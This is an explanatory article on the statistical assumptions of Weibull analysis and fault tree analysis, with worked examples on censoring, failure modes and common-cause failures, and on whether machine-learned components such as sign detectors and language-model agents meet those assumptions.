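# The assumptions of Weibull analysis and fault trees, and whether machine-learned components meet them

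## What are these two methods for, and why might a learned component not fit them?

Weibull analysis and fault tree analysis are standard methods in reliability engineering, which estimates how often equipment will fail and looks for ways to reduce failures. Weibull analysis uses records of when things failed to estimate how the risk of failure changes with age. A manufacturer might use it to price a warranty or decide how many spare parts to stock. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident, traces it back to the part failures that could produce it, and combines their probabilities to estimate the probability of the accident. Engineers often use the two methods together, since a Weibull curve for a valve can provide the valve's probability of failure for a fault tree.

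Engineers developed both methods for hardware. Many systems now also contain software trained on data. How far the same calculations apply to this software is unclear and depends on what the methods assume.

### Reliability and failure

In engineering, reliability is the probability that an item does a stated job for a stated time under stated conditions. This is close to the wording of *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. A fuel pump's reliability is therefore always for something specific, such as delivering a certain flow over 4,000 hours of driving, in a certain climate and with a certain level of maintenance. Time can also be measured in operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear, according to Electropedia's second entry for *reliability* (2015). The engineer and the customer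 choose what counts as a failure, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Electropedia has separate entries for *failure* (2015), failure mode and *failure mechanism* (2015). A failure is the loss of the ability to perform as required, such as when a fuel pump no longer delivers enough fuel. A failure mode is the way this happens; the pump may seize or leak, for example. A failure mechanism is the physical, chemical or logical process that leads to the failure. If repeated loading opens small cracks in the steel of the pump's bearing until the bearing jams, the mode is seizure and the mechanism is fatigue cracking. Corrosion can also jam a bearing, so one mode can have several mechanisms.

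Engineers also distinguish random failures from systematic ones. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* page, from a drilling-industry glossary, reprints the definitions of an international technical report on safety systems. Nobody can predict a random failure with certainty, but its rate may be predictable, which is enough for calculating probabilities. Bearing fatigue is an example. A systematic failure occurs with probability 1 whenever certain conditions arise, because of something in the design or manufacture. Suppose the pump's designer chose a grease that stiffens in severe cold. Every pump of that design will then seize on a cold enough morning, and replacing it with another of the same design won't fix the problem. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an engineer can reproduce such a failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. Software bugs belong to this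 class because they are present from the start and certain inputs trigger them.

The boundary between the two classes is less clear than the definitions suggest. One standard definition attributes random hardware failure to degradation of the hardware. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Morgan (2018) called this incomplete and gave the example of a few stray photons that change a bit in memory.

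Two functions describe random failures over time. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. The hazard rate is the rate of failure at a given moment among the units that have not failed yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may change in the next. In the NIST handbook's example, a fuel pump runs 800 hours a year and its lifetime follows a Weibull curve. About 30% of pumps fail within five years, so S(4,000 hours) is about 0.70. The hazard rate rises from about 6 failures per 100,000 pump-hours at the end of the first year to about 13 at the end of the fifth, as the pumps wear out.

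For most products, a graph of the hazard rate over a lifetime is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls quickly as the weak units fail, stays low and roughly level for most of the useful life, and rises again as materials wear.

### Where the methods came from

The Weibull distribution came out of research on why materials break. Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer, consulted for firms such as Saab and Bofors and studied fatigue and the properties of ball and roller bearings, according to Random Services' *Weibull, Waloddi (1887–1979)*. Weibull's *A statistical theory of the strength of materials* (1939) is based on the idea that flaws are scattered at random through any material, so nominally identical specimens break at different loads. In *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability* (1951), Weibull used the example of a chain, which fails when any link fails.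 If the links fail independently and each has a 0.99 probability of holding a given load, a chain of 100 links has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of holding it. Weibull chose the simplest formula that suited this argument and tried it on seven data sets, including the strength of a steel, the size of fly ash particles and the breadth of beans. The formula fitted three of them well, but it fitted the other four only after Weibull divided each into two populations. In one of these four, a set of fatigue tests on steel, the calculation put 70% of the specimens in one group, and separate strength measurements put 14 of 20 specimens, also 70%, in a weaker group, so the tests had probably included two materials. Weibull offered the formula as a practical tool and had "never been of the opinion that this function is always valid".

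Fault trees came out of concern about accidental missile launches. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who developed the technique for the US Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of Minuteman, a nuclear-armed missile. The Air Force could not wait for accidental launches to count them, so it had to estimate their probability from the parts. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, reprints the method section of the Bell Laboratories study of September 1962, which introduces the idea with a household hot-water tank. The tank bursts if its relief valve fails to act and the heat also stays on because the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve has failed. An analyst who knows how often these parts fail can calculate the chance of a burst without ever having seen one. Boeing also instructed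 the other contractors on the missile to start from the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated, to assume that failures occur at random, and to break each branch down until they could readily substantiate a probability. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* describes how Boeing later modified the concept for use on computers, and the method has since become common in the nuclear and chemical industries.

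### Learned components and open environments

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier, which labels pictures, or a language model, which generates text piece by piece. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. For example, the controller of a hot-water tank might contain an instruction to close the gas valve above 65 degrees. A reviewer can read that instruction, ask whether 65 is the right number, and test the controller at 64 and 66.

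Nobody knows how to write such a rule for recognizing a stop sign in every light and from every angle. Instead, developers collect many labelled pictures and set up a network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm passes a picture through the network, compares the output with the correct label, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network labels most of the examples correctly. Whatever rule it now follows is contained in the parameter values, and a reviewer cannot read it there the way they would read a line of code.

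Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, draw a similar contrast within AI. Older expert systems worked from explicit rules that people could inspect. A modern generative model may print a chain of reasoning, but that chain may not reflect how the model produced its answer. A language-model agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step, calls tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and acts on the results. Its failures can come from the model, a tool, stale information in its memory or overly broad permissions, so Pan and colleagues assess the reliability of the whole system.

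Training data also partly replaces a specification. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) treats the training set as part of what defines a component's operating environment, so an object missing from the training set lies outside the intended conditions. A bearing's operating conditions can be described by a few quantities, such as load, speed, temperature and lubrication, and an engineer can state a range for each. An open environment is one where nobody can list the possible inputs in advance, and where the inputs may change or an adversary may choose them. A public road is an open environment because snow can cover half a sign, a town can adopt a new sign design, or someone can put tape over a numeral. The inbox of an agent that answers email is another, because anyone can write to it.

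### A pump bearing and a sign detector

The difference is easiest to see by comparing two parts of the same car, the bearing in its fuel pump and a detector that finds traffic signs in camera images.

Fifty bearings from one batch, run at the same load, will fail at different times because each has different flaws in its steel. A Weibull curve describes the spread of these failure times. Use damages the metal, so an old bearing is more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, and replacing it brings the risk back down.

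Fifty copies of the sign detector with the same parameters normally return the same answer for the same image. If that answer is wrong, all fifty copies are wrong, and rerunning or reinstalling the software does not correct it. The detector also does not wear out, because its parameters have the same values after 10,000 hours as on the first day, although the lens and the processor age like other hardware. By the definitions above, its error on that image is a systematic failure.

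The detector tends to fail when the scene is unlike its training data. Hong and colleagues examined 126 incidents in a public database of AI failures and linked 72 to reliability; 29 of the 72 involved deaths or injuries. Prediction errors were among the typical causes, and they attribute many of these errors to distribution shift, a mismatch between the environment a component operates in and the one its training data came from. They also doubt that calendar time is the right scale for such components, and prefer the number of calls for an algorithm and the number of miles for a self-driving car.

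When a detector misreads a road sign, the chance lies in which scene the car encounters. Nobody knows which scene will come next, so the error may seem as random to the driver as a seized pump. Any probability of failure therefore has to refer to the detector's operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use.

### The conditions behind the numbers

Pan and colleagues consider the established principles of reliability engineering a usable foundation for AI systems, provided that engineers reinterpret terms such as stress, repair and exposure (the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred). Whether a particular calculation is still valid after that reinterpretation depends on the conditions it requires. Statisticians usually state two of these together as IID (independent and identically distributed). Observations are independent if knowing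 some of them doesn't help predict the others, and identically distributed if all come from the same distribution, which Weibull's mixed batch of steel did not. Another condition, stable variation, means that the causes that produced the variation in the data will stay the same in the future, so that past frequencies predict future ones.

| Condition | Method that uses it | Reason to doubt it for learned components |
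|---|---|---|
| A defined failure and time scale | Both | Pan and colleagues find no agreed definition of failure, and operators rarely record exposure. |
| Known failure modes | Both: Weibull analysis fits a curve to each mode, and a fault tree has to include every mode that matters | An open environment can produce failures that nobody has listed. |
| Understood mechanisms | Both, above all Weibull analysis when engineers extrapolate from tests at high stress | Engineers cannot read the rule that a component follows from its parameters. |
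| Independence | Both: between units in Weibull analysis, between basic events (the lowest-level failures) in a fault tree | Agents built on the same model tend to fail together. |
| Identical distribution | Weibull analysis directly, and fault trees through the failure rates they borrow | Records often mix different model versions, tasks and users. |
| Stable variation | Both | Developers update models, the world changes, and adversaries adapt. |

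## How does Weibull analysis work, and what must be true for it to work?

Weibull analysis fits one formula, S(t) = exp(-(t/s)^k), to a record of failures. The engineer estimates only two numbers, the shape k and the scale s. The formula gives a probability of failure at every age, including ages at which nobody has seen a unit fail. How much to trust these probabilities depends on where the formula comes from and what kind of record it was fitted to.

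### From a chain to a survival curve

Weibull's chain can also describe failure over time instead of under a load. The chain survives only if every link does. If each of its n links survives beyond time t with probability S₁(t), and the links fail independently, the chain survives beyond t with probability S₁(t)^n.

This step assumes that the links fail independently. If the 100 links in Weibull's example all came from one bar of steel and always held or broke together, the chain would hold with probability 0.99 instead of 0.37.

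Every survival function can be written as exp(-φ(t)), where φ starts at zero and never decreases. Weibull used this form because a chain of n links then has the survival function exp(-nφ(t)), which multiplies the exponent by n. He chose the simplest qualifying function for φ, a power of t. With φ(t) = ct^k, the chain's survival function is exp(-nct^k). Defining s as (nc)^(-1/k) turns this into S(t) = exp(-(t/s)^k).

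A chain of n links follows the same formula as a single link, with the same k but with s divided by n^(1/k). With k = 2, a chain of 100 links has a tenth of the scale of a single link. Weibull's original version also had a threshold below which nothing fails. According to NIST, an engineer who knows from the physics that a part cannot fail in its first 300 hours can subtract 300 from every recorded time and use the two-parameter formula.

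In 1951 Weibull thought it "utterly hopeless" to expect a theoretical basis for the distribution of properties such as the strength of machine parts. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in big samples, provides a partial one. Suppose a link's probability of failing by time t is roughly ct^k when t is small. All n links then survive with probability (1 - ct^k)^n, which approaches exp(-nct^k) as n grows. When there are many links, the first failure comes very early, so only the early end of each link's distribution matters. This is why the Weibull form recurs in otherwise dissimilar products. For example, the insulation in a capacitor contains many microscopic flaws, and the capacitor fails when the first of them breaks down.

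The theorem gives a Weibull limit only if each component's probability of failing by time t behaves like a power of t when t is small. NIST's description of the limit as independent of the components' distribution is therefore slightly too broad. The lognormal distribution (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve) doesn't meet this condition, and the smallest of many lognormal lifetimes tends to a different limit.

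There must also be many links, because the Weibull distribution only appears as a limit when n becomes large. NIST compares the theorem to a race among a large number of roughly equal runners, whose winning times are likely to follow a Weibull distribution. If one or two mechanisms cause nearly all the failures, the argument does not apply to the part as a whole. *The New Weibull Handbook* (Abernethy, 2023) credits the statistician E. J. Gumbel with proving that the Weibull distribution is the best model for the first failure of a part with multiple failure modes. NIST's account fits the derivation better because it includes the need for a large number.

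### The shape k and the bathtub curve

The hazard rate is the slope of -ln S(t), which gives

h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k-1).

If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls with age. With k = 0.5, a unit that has run for 400 hours has half the hazard rate it had at 100 hours. If k equals 1, the hazard rate is constant at 1/s, and the Weibull distribution becomes the exponential distribution. A used unit is then as good as a new one, so replacing it early achieves nothing. NIST mentions failures triggered by cosmic rays, which arrive at a constant rate regardless of the equipment's age. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with age, and with k = 2 it doubles whenever the age doubles. In all three cases, the scale s is the age by which about 63% of units have failed, because S(s) = exp(-1), or about 0.37.

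On the bathtub curve, k is below 1 in the early period, near 1 in the long flat period and above 1 during wear-out. *Knowledge Informed Machine Learning using a Weibull-based Loss Function* (von Hahn and Mechefske, 2022) attributes early failures in bearings to manufacturing defects and installation errors. According to NIST, the early period typically lasts several weeks to a few months.

Producing a bathtub-shaped hazard rate takes at least two Weibull curves, because the hazard rate of a single curve moves in only one direction. Suppose every unit is exposed to a defect mode with k = 0.5 and s = 1,000,000 hours, and to a wear-out mode with k = 4 and s = 20,000 hours. If the two modes act independently, their hazard rates add. The total is about 5 failures per 100,000 unit-hours at an age of 100 hours, about 1 between 3,000 and 5,000 hours, and 3 at 10,000 hours.

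### How survivors enter the calculation

Most reliability tests end before every unit has failed. For each surviving unit, the engineer knows only a lower bound on the failure time. Such observations are censored. *Introduction to Reliability Analysis Using Weibull Engineering* (Fulton, 2022) calls them "suspensions", and *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis*, a textbook chapter, calls this kind of censoring right censoring.

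Censoring can arise in several ways. A laboratory may stop a test at a preset time or after a preset number of failures. Managers rarely accept the second plan because nobody can tell them when the test will end. In the field, units enter service on different dates, so their ages differ when the engineer collects the data. Sometimes the engineer learns only that a unit failed between two inspections.

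To estimate k and s, engineers usually maximize the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record, regarded as a function of k and s. Each unit contributes one factor:

- A unit that failed at time t contributes h(t)S(t), because it survived until t and then failed.
- A unit still running at time t contributes S(t).
- A unit that failed between inspections at times a and b contributes S(a) - S(b).

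Multiplying the factors assumes that the units fail independently. With r exact failure times and the rest still running, the logarithm of the product is

r ln k - rk ln s + (k - 1) × (sum of ln t over the failures) - (sum of (t/s)^k over all units).

For any fixed k, setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best estimate of s:

s = (sum of t^k over all units / r)^(1/k).

The sum includes the survivors, but r counts only the failures. Leaving out the survivors can therefore make the estimate badly wrong. Fulton warns that warranty records contain the ages of failed units but may lack the ages of those still working.

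### Ten units and several answers

Suppose an engineer runs ten units for 1,000 hours. Three fail, at 400, 600 and 800 hours, and seven are still running at the end. The engineer wants the probability that a new unit fails within its first 50 hours.

If the engineer assumes k = 2, the squares of the ten times add up to 8,160,000. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives s of about 1,649 hours, and the probability of failure by 50 hours is about 0.0009. If the engineer assumes k = 1 instead, the ten times add up to 8,800 hours, s is about 2,933 hours, and the probability is about 0.017. That is some 18 times higher, from the same ten units. (An engineer who ignored the seven survivors and assumed k = 1 would get an s of just 600 hours.)

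| Assumed k | Estimated s (hours) | Probability of failure by 1,000 hours | Probability of failure by 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,613 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2,933 | 0.29 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 1,649 | 0.31 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 1,198 | 0.33 | 0.0000001 |

All four curves match the test result of 3 failures in 10 units, but their estimates for the first 50 hours, when nothing failed, differ by a factor of more than 500,000. The test provides little evidence for choosing among them. The likelihood is highest at a k of about 2.03, but at k = 2 it is only 1.9 times its value at k = 1. An approximate 95% interval for k runs from about 0.5 (a falling hazard rate) to about 5 (steep wear-out).

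The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of units tested. According to NIST, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. NIST's rule of thumb is that ten exact failure times usually give reasonable estimates. With fewer than ten, the shape may be hard to estimate, and with fewer than five, the results are often very inaccurate. Ten failures can still give a poor estimate, however. NIST simulated a test of 20 units with k = 1.5 and s = 500 hours, and ended it at 500 hours, when ten had failed. The fitted k was 1.46, close to the true value, but the fitted s was 657 hours, about 30% too high.

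Abernethy, by contrast, reports that the method works with as few as two or three failures, which matters in aerospace, where waiting for more is undesirable. The two positions are easier to reconcile if k comes from outside the sample. When a plant has had only a few failures, von Hahn and Mechefske take k from general experience, 2.0 for ball bearings and 1.5 for roller bearings, and estimate only s, with the formula above. They also suggest borrowing k from a similar plant with a longer history. Engineers call this procedure Weibayes. Fulton recommends it for small samples but adds that it requires a library of past Weibull results, sorted by type of equipment, usage and failure. ReliaSoft's *1P-Weibull MLE Solution for Multiple Right Censored Data*, a software test case, also estimates only one parameter, from data with six failures and more than 1,600 survivors.

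So the estimate for early life can come almost entirely from the library. That is defensible for a ball bearing, because many earlier bearings failed by the same mechanism. It would be hard to defend for a new kind of part, because k = 2 would be a guess that strongly affects the result.

The choice of the Weibull formula is itself an assumption of this kind. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Weibull distribution*, every Weibull curve has a lognormal curve that stays within 0.038 of it. A test of ten units cannot detect a gap that small, but 0.038 is about 40 times the 0.0009 in the example. NIST notes that the two models may fit the same small data set equally well and still predict failure rates that differ by orders of magnitude under conditions far from the test. It advises choosing between them by the failure mechanism. The Weibull distribution suits a unit that has many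 similar flaws and fails when the first of them does. The lognormal suits damage that grows in proportion to the damage already there, and NIST lists corrosion and crack growth as likely cases.

### One mechanism per curve

Each Weibull curve should describe a single failure mechanism. Engineers can check this with a plot. Taking logarithms twice turns the survival formula into

ln(-ln S(t)) = k ln t - k ln s,

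which is a straight line in ln t with slope k. If the estimated points lie close to a line, the data are consistent with a Weibull distribution. The first few points scatter more than the rest, so NIST advises giving them less weight.

A mix of failure mechanisms bends the line on a Weibull plot. When every unit can fail from either an early defect or later wear-out, the line starts shallow and becomes steeper. When only some units have the defect, the line tends to rise quickly, flatten once those units have failed, and rise again as the others wear out. Weibull used such a plot on the steel fatigue tests that turned out to include two materials. The mixture was not visible in an ordinary frequency curve of the same data.

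The standard remedy is to sort the failures by mode and fit each mode separately. Sorting takes work because somebody has to find the root cause of every failure. When the engineer fits one mode, a unit that failed in another way counts as a censored observation, since it had survived the first mode until then. The engineer then combines the curves in a competing-risks model, in which the unit fails as soon as any one mode occurs. The unit's survival probability is the product of the survival probabilities for the modes, and its hazard rate is the sum of the modes' hazard rates.

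Suppose a technician in the ten-unit test finds that the failure at 400 hours came from a bad solder joint and the other two from wear. Wear now has two failures, and with k = 2 its scale is about 2,020 hours. Solder has one failure, and if earlier solder defects followed a curve with k = 0.5, its scale is about 86,500 hours. Together, the two modes give a probability of failure by 50 hours of about 0.024, nearly all of it from solder. That is 26 times the answer from a single curve with k = 2. Identifying the cause of the failures changed the estimate more than testing twice as many units would have.

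The competing-risks model requires that the failure modes act independently until the unit fails, and failure records alone cannot confirm this. Each unit fails once, so nobody sees when the other mode would have caused it to fail. For example, a pump that runs hot may be close to both seizing and leaking, but the record will show only the one that happened first. Meeker, Escobar and Pascual (2022) list this problem as the "nonidentifiability of dependence among failure modes" in *Statistical Methods for Reliability Data*, a standard text. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence from their knowledge of the failure mechanisms.

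Sorting by statistics alone, without looking at the broken parts, is riskier because, as Weibull pointed out, a sum of enough simple curves can imitate any distribution. Weibull thought the components were more likely to reflect real causes when they were few and the observations were many. The two groups in the steel data had a physical explanation, but Weibull could not tell whether the two groups in the breadths of beans and the heights of British men were real.

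### Similar units, independent lifetimes

A Weibull curve describes a population of units made to one design, from the same materials, by the same process. Real populations are often less uniform. A supplier changes an alloy, or one factory solders at a lower temperature than another. Suppose 5% of units have a defect that makes them fail within 500 hours, and the rest last about 20,000 hours. A test that stops at 1,000 hours will record failures only among the defective units. The fitted hazard rate will fall with age, and an engineer who extrapolates it will conclude that old units are very unlikely to fail, even as the other 95% approach wear-out. *Statistical Methods for Reliability Data* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) includes a case study entitled "Dangers of Censoring in a Mixed Population".

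The hazard rate of a mixed population can fall even if no unit improves, because the weaker ones fail first. A fitted k below 1 is therefore weak evidence that units get better with age. The same doubt applies when AI tasks differ in ways nobody has recorded.

If the engineer knows what distinguishes the units, a model can correct for those differences using covariates, which are recorded properties such as the supplier, temperature or load. It can't correct for differences that weren't recorded. In the proportional hazards model, each combination of covariates multiplies a common hazard rate by a constant. For Weibull lifetimes, this has the same effect as changing s and leaving k alone. According to NIST, this is true only of the Weibull family, which includes the exponential. For example, if a heavier load halves s and k is 2, the hazard rate is four times as high at every age.

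Lifetimes also have to be independent. If ten units on a test rack share a power supply, a voltage surge may destroy three of them at once. The likelihood calculation would treat these as three independent failures, although one event caused them all. Confidence intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so if nine recorded failures came from three surges that each destroyed three units, the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as the one the software reports.

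### Honest censoring, steady stress and the right clock

The likelihood treats a unit that left the test without failing as typical of all the units that had reached the same age. This assumption is wrong when people remove units because they look likely to fail, which statisticians call informative censoring. Suppose a mechanic in the ten-unit test had heard two units grinding and pulled them at 600 and 800 hours, just before they would have failed, and the log listed them as survivors. The sum of squares would stay the same, but r would drop from 3 to 1. With k = 2, s would rise from 1,649 to 2,857 hours, and the estimated probability of failure by 50 hours would fall to a third of what it was, so the units would look more durable than they are. A more accurate log would record the two removals as failures, or the engineer could model the grinding itself.

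Stress must also stay as it was when the data came in. Fulton calls reliability "a moving target" because it can change with loading, environment, manufacturing quality and maintenance practice. If a fleet of vans moves from motorway deliveries to short city trips, its old starter-motor curve describes a pattern of use that no longer exists. Nothing in the curve will reveal this until new failures arrive. (In accelerated tests, engineers raise the stress on purpose and need a further model to translate the results back to normal use.)

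The last requirement is a measure of age that tracks whatever wears the unit out. For the starter motor, that is probably the number of starts. Two vans of the same age may differ tenfold in starts, so a curve fitted to calendar age would mix differences in driving with differences in durability. This would make the spread of lifetimes look wider and k look lower than they really are. Some parts need more than one measure, such as a rubber seal that wears with use and also hardens on the shelf. Each measure also needs a clear starting point. If a company's records begin when it bought its machines second-hand, a machine recorded as having run for 100 hours may have 5,000 hours of wear.

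### Machines that fail more than once

A lifetime distribution describes units that fail once and leave the population. For a repairable system, such as a bus that returns to the road after each repair, analysts instead count the failures up to a given age. NIST writes M(t) for the average of this count over many similar systems, and calls the slope of M(t) the repair rate, or the rate of occurrence of failures. NIST considers it incorrect to call this slope a hazard rate, because that term applies only to first failures.

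Fitting a Weibull curve to the gaps between a bus's failures, as if each gap were a separate unit's lifetime, ignores the order of the gaps, which can show whether the bus is getting better or worse. Suppose one bus runs 100, 200, 400 and then 800 hours between failures, and another runs 800, 400, 200 and then 100. The first bus is improving and the second may be near the end of its life, but the Weibull fit is the same for both because it uses the same four gaps.

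Treating the gaps as lifetimes is correct only if each repair makes the system as good as new, so that the gaps are IID. Replacing a whole pump may come close to this, but replacing one hose on an old engine leaves every other part as old as it was. A common model for that situation is the power-law process, in which M(t) = (t/s)^b. The time to first failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape b, so some engineers call the model a "Weibull process". NIST advises against the name because it leads people to confuse two different models. When b is below 1, failures become less frequent over time, and engineers use the model to track reliability growth during development.

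The type of repair can greatly change the probability of another failure. For example, if a machine with b = 2 and s = 1,000 hours fails at 1,000 hours and the repair makes it as good as new, the probability of another failure within 100 hours is about 1%. If the repair only gets it running again, with its wear unchanged, the probability is about 19%. An engineer therefore has to know what the repair did, as well as when the failure occurred, before choosing a model.

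## How does a fault tree produce a probability, and what must be true for it to be right?

A fault tree combines the failure probabilities of individual parts, some of which may come from Weibull curves. The arithmetic is simple, but including the right events and assigning them the right probabilities is harder.

### From the top event down

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses a small pumping system as an example. Water reaches a reactor through one valve and either of two pumps. Suppose that both pumps draw power from one electrical supply, which the original example leaves out.

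The analyst first chooses the top event, which is the accident or loss to analyze. Here it is "no water reaches the reactor when it is needed". The wording should state both what goes wrong and when, because a closed valve is a fault only when water is needed. One system can need several trees. Analysts of the Minuteman missile drew three, including one for accidental motor ignition.

The analyst then looks for the immediate causes of the top event, and then for the causes of those. Vesely and colleagues warn against skipping steps. If the analyst lists "no water goes in" as the only cause of "no water comes out of the pumps", the tree will miss the case in which water goes in but the pumps are broken. The analyst stops at the basic events, which are usually failures of parts for which somebody has data.

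Gates connect the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. A voting gate requires a set number, such as two out of three. The tree for the pumping system has four gates:

- No water reaches the reactor if the valve is stuck closed (V) OR both pumping lines are down.
- Both pumping lines are down if line 1 is down AND line 2 is down.
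- Line 1 is down if pump 1 is broken (P₁) OR the electrical supply is dead (E).
- Line 2 is down if pump 2 is broken (P₂) OR the electrical supply is dead (E).

The top event is V or [(P₁ or E) and (P₂ or E)]. Multiplying out the square brackets gives four combinations: P₁ with P₂, P₁ with E, E with P₂, and E with itself, which is just E. Since a dead supply alone stops the water, the two combinations that add a broken pump to it are redundant. That leaves three minimal cut sets: {V}, {E} and {P₁, P₂}.

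This list is useful before anyone has assigned a probability. Two of the three minimal cut sets contain only one event, so either of those events alone can cause the system to fail, despite the second pump. For larger trees, analysts use software. The number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of basic events, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. Analysts often keep only the small sets, because it is rare for many parts to fail together.

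### From cut sets to a probability

Suppose the valve sticks with probability 0.0002, the supply is dead with probability 0.0005, and each pump is broken with probability 0.01. If the four events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities in it, so the pair of pumps contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. No event appears in more than one minimal cut set, and the exact probability of the top event is therefore

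1 - (1 - 0.0002)(1 - 0.0005)(1 - 0.0001) = 0.00079983.

Adding the probabilities of the three cut sets gives 0.0008. This sum, called the rare-event approximation, ignores the small chance that two cut sets occur together.

Calculating the original tree gate by gate, from the bottom up, would have given a wrong answer. Each line is down with probability 0.0105, and multiplying the two lines gives 0.00011. Adding the valve brings the total to 0.00031, less than half the correct figure, because the multiplication counts a failure of the shared supply as two independent events. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme example of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The output also has probability 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01.

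When cut sets share events, an exact answer requires inclusion-exclusion. The analyst adds the probabilities of the cut sets, subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, adds back that of each triple, and so on. In another of their examples, a computer fails if two of its three memory units fail, each with probability 0.1. Each pair of units is a cut set with probability 0.01, so the three cut sets add up to 0.03. Any two of them occur together only if all three units fail, which has probability 0.001, so the exact answer is 0.03 - 3 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.028.

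Vesely and colleagues put the error of the rare-event approximation at about 10% when each event has a probability below 0.1. This figure is too low for a tree with many cut sets. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example, ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each sum to 1, although the true probability is 0.65. It is safer to check the total. If the probabilities of independent cut sets add up to less than about 0.2, the sum is at most about 10% too high. In the kind of tree discussed here, the approximation can only overstate the risk.

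The separate terms also show where to spend money. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) analyzes an emergency shutdown system with two ways of detecting a hazard and two valves to contain it. The system has seven minimal cut sets and a failure probability of about 0.000045. The pair of valves accounts for about 95% of that probability, so better sensors would make almost no difference.

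### Two channels and a shared cause

Duplicating a part is a standard way to make a system safer, but the calculated benefit depends heavily on the parts failing independently. Vesely and colleagues consider two amplifiers in parallel, each of which fails with probability 0.001. If the amplifiers fail independently and the system fails only when both do, the system fails with probability one in a million.

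But the two amplifiers may come from the same faulty batch, or share a room that overheats. The beta-factor model is a simple way to include such causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability q, two channels fail together with a probability of about

βq + ((1 - β)q)².

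With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0001 to the system's probability of failure, and independent failures contribute 0.0000008. The total is about one in ten thousand, roughly 100 times what it would be if the channels were independent.

| Fraction of failures with a shared cause (β) | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
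| 0.01 | 11 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 0.1 | 101 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 1 | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

A third channel would reduce the risk a thousandfold if the channels were independent, but with β = 0.1 it reduces the risk by less than 1%. Separating the channels, or building them differently, would reduce it far more.

In the tree, the shared cause becomes a separate basic event, connected by an OR gate to each channel it can disable. Ruijters and Stoelinga stress that software cannot find such causes from the tree alone. Somebody has to go through the cut sets and look for what their parts have in common, such as a manufacturer or, for two learned components, what might be shared training data. β is hard to measure because double failures are rare. Analysts often borrow its value from similar equipment, much as engineers borrow k in a Weibayes analysis,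 and the result is then nearly proportional to that value.

### Failures that make other failures likelier

One failure can also lead to another. When one pump stops, the other may have to carry the whole load and wear out faster. The correct formula for an AND gate is the probability of the first event times the probability of the second given the first. If pump 2 fails with probability 0.05 once pump 1 has failed, instead of 0.01, the probability that both fail is 0.0005 instead of 0.0001, and the probability that no water reaches the reactor rises from 0.0008 to 0.0012.

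Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, describe a method for such cases that keeps most of the ordinary tree. The analyst groups the dependent events, such as the failures of three parts that share a load, and builds a small separate model of how they interact. That model gives a probability for every combination of working and failed parts in the group, and the analyst uses these joint probabilities instead of multiplying the individual ones.

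Analysts also use pessimistic assumptions to cover dependencies they haven't modelled. Tolo and Andrews object that this leaves an "unknown level of conservatism", so the estimate may still be too low, or so high that the design becomes needlessly expensive. Modelling the dependencies is better but takes more data. Ten events that can each occur or not have 1,024 possible combinations, and failure records may cover only a few of them.

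### Events that nobody put in

A tree also has to contain every event that matters. Vesely and colleagues say that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only those the analyst considers most credible. They also say that identifying every hazard or every failure mode is impossible for complex systems.

Missing events matter more when the calculated probability is small. If an analyst includes events with probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and leaves out others of about 1 in 10,000, the omission barely affects the total. If the designer then duplicates the parts in the tree, the calculated risk falls to one in a million. The omitted events still have probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, so the system is at least 100 times more likely to fail than calculated. Vesely and colleagues mention "absurd numbers" such as 10^-16, which mean that the system will fail in some way the analyst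 did not consider.

The missing event can be as ordinary as a routine check. In another of their examples, hardware failures make a system unavailable with a probability of one in a million per month. Technicians also shut it down for a five-minute check every month. Five minutes is about 0.0001 of a month, so the check causes about 100 times as much unavailability as the hardware.

No extension of the method can supply an event that nobody has thought of. To look for missing events, analysts can work out what each possible part failure would do (failure mode and effects analysis), read incident reports, or bring in outside reviewers. These measures work best for familiar equipment with a long record, and a learned component in an open environment has no such record.

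### Parts that are neither working nor broken

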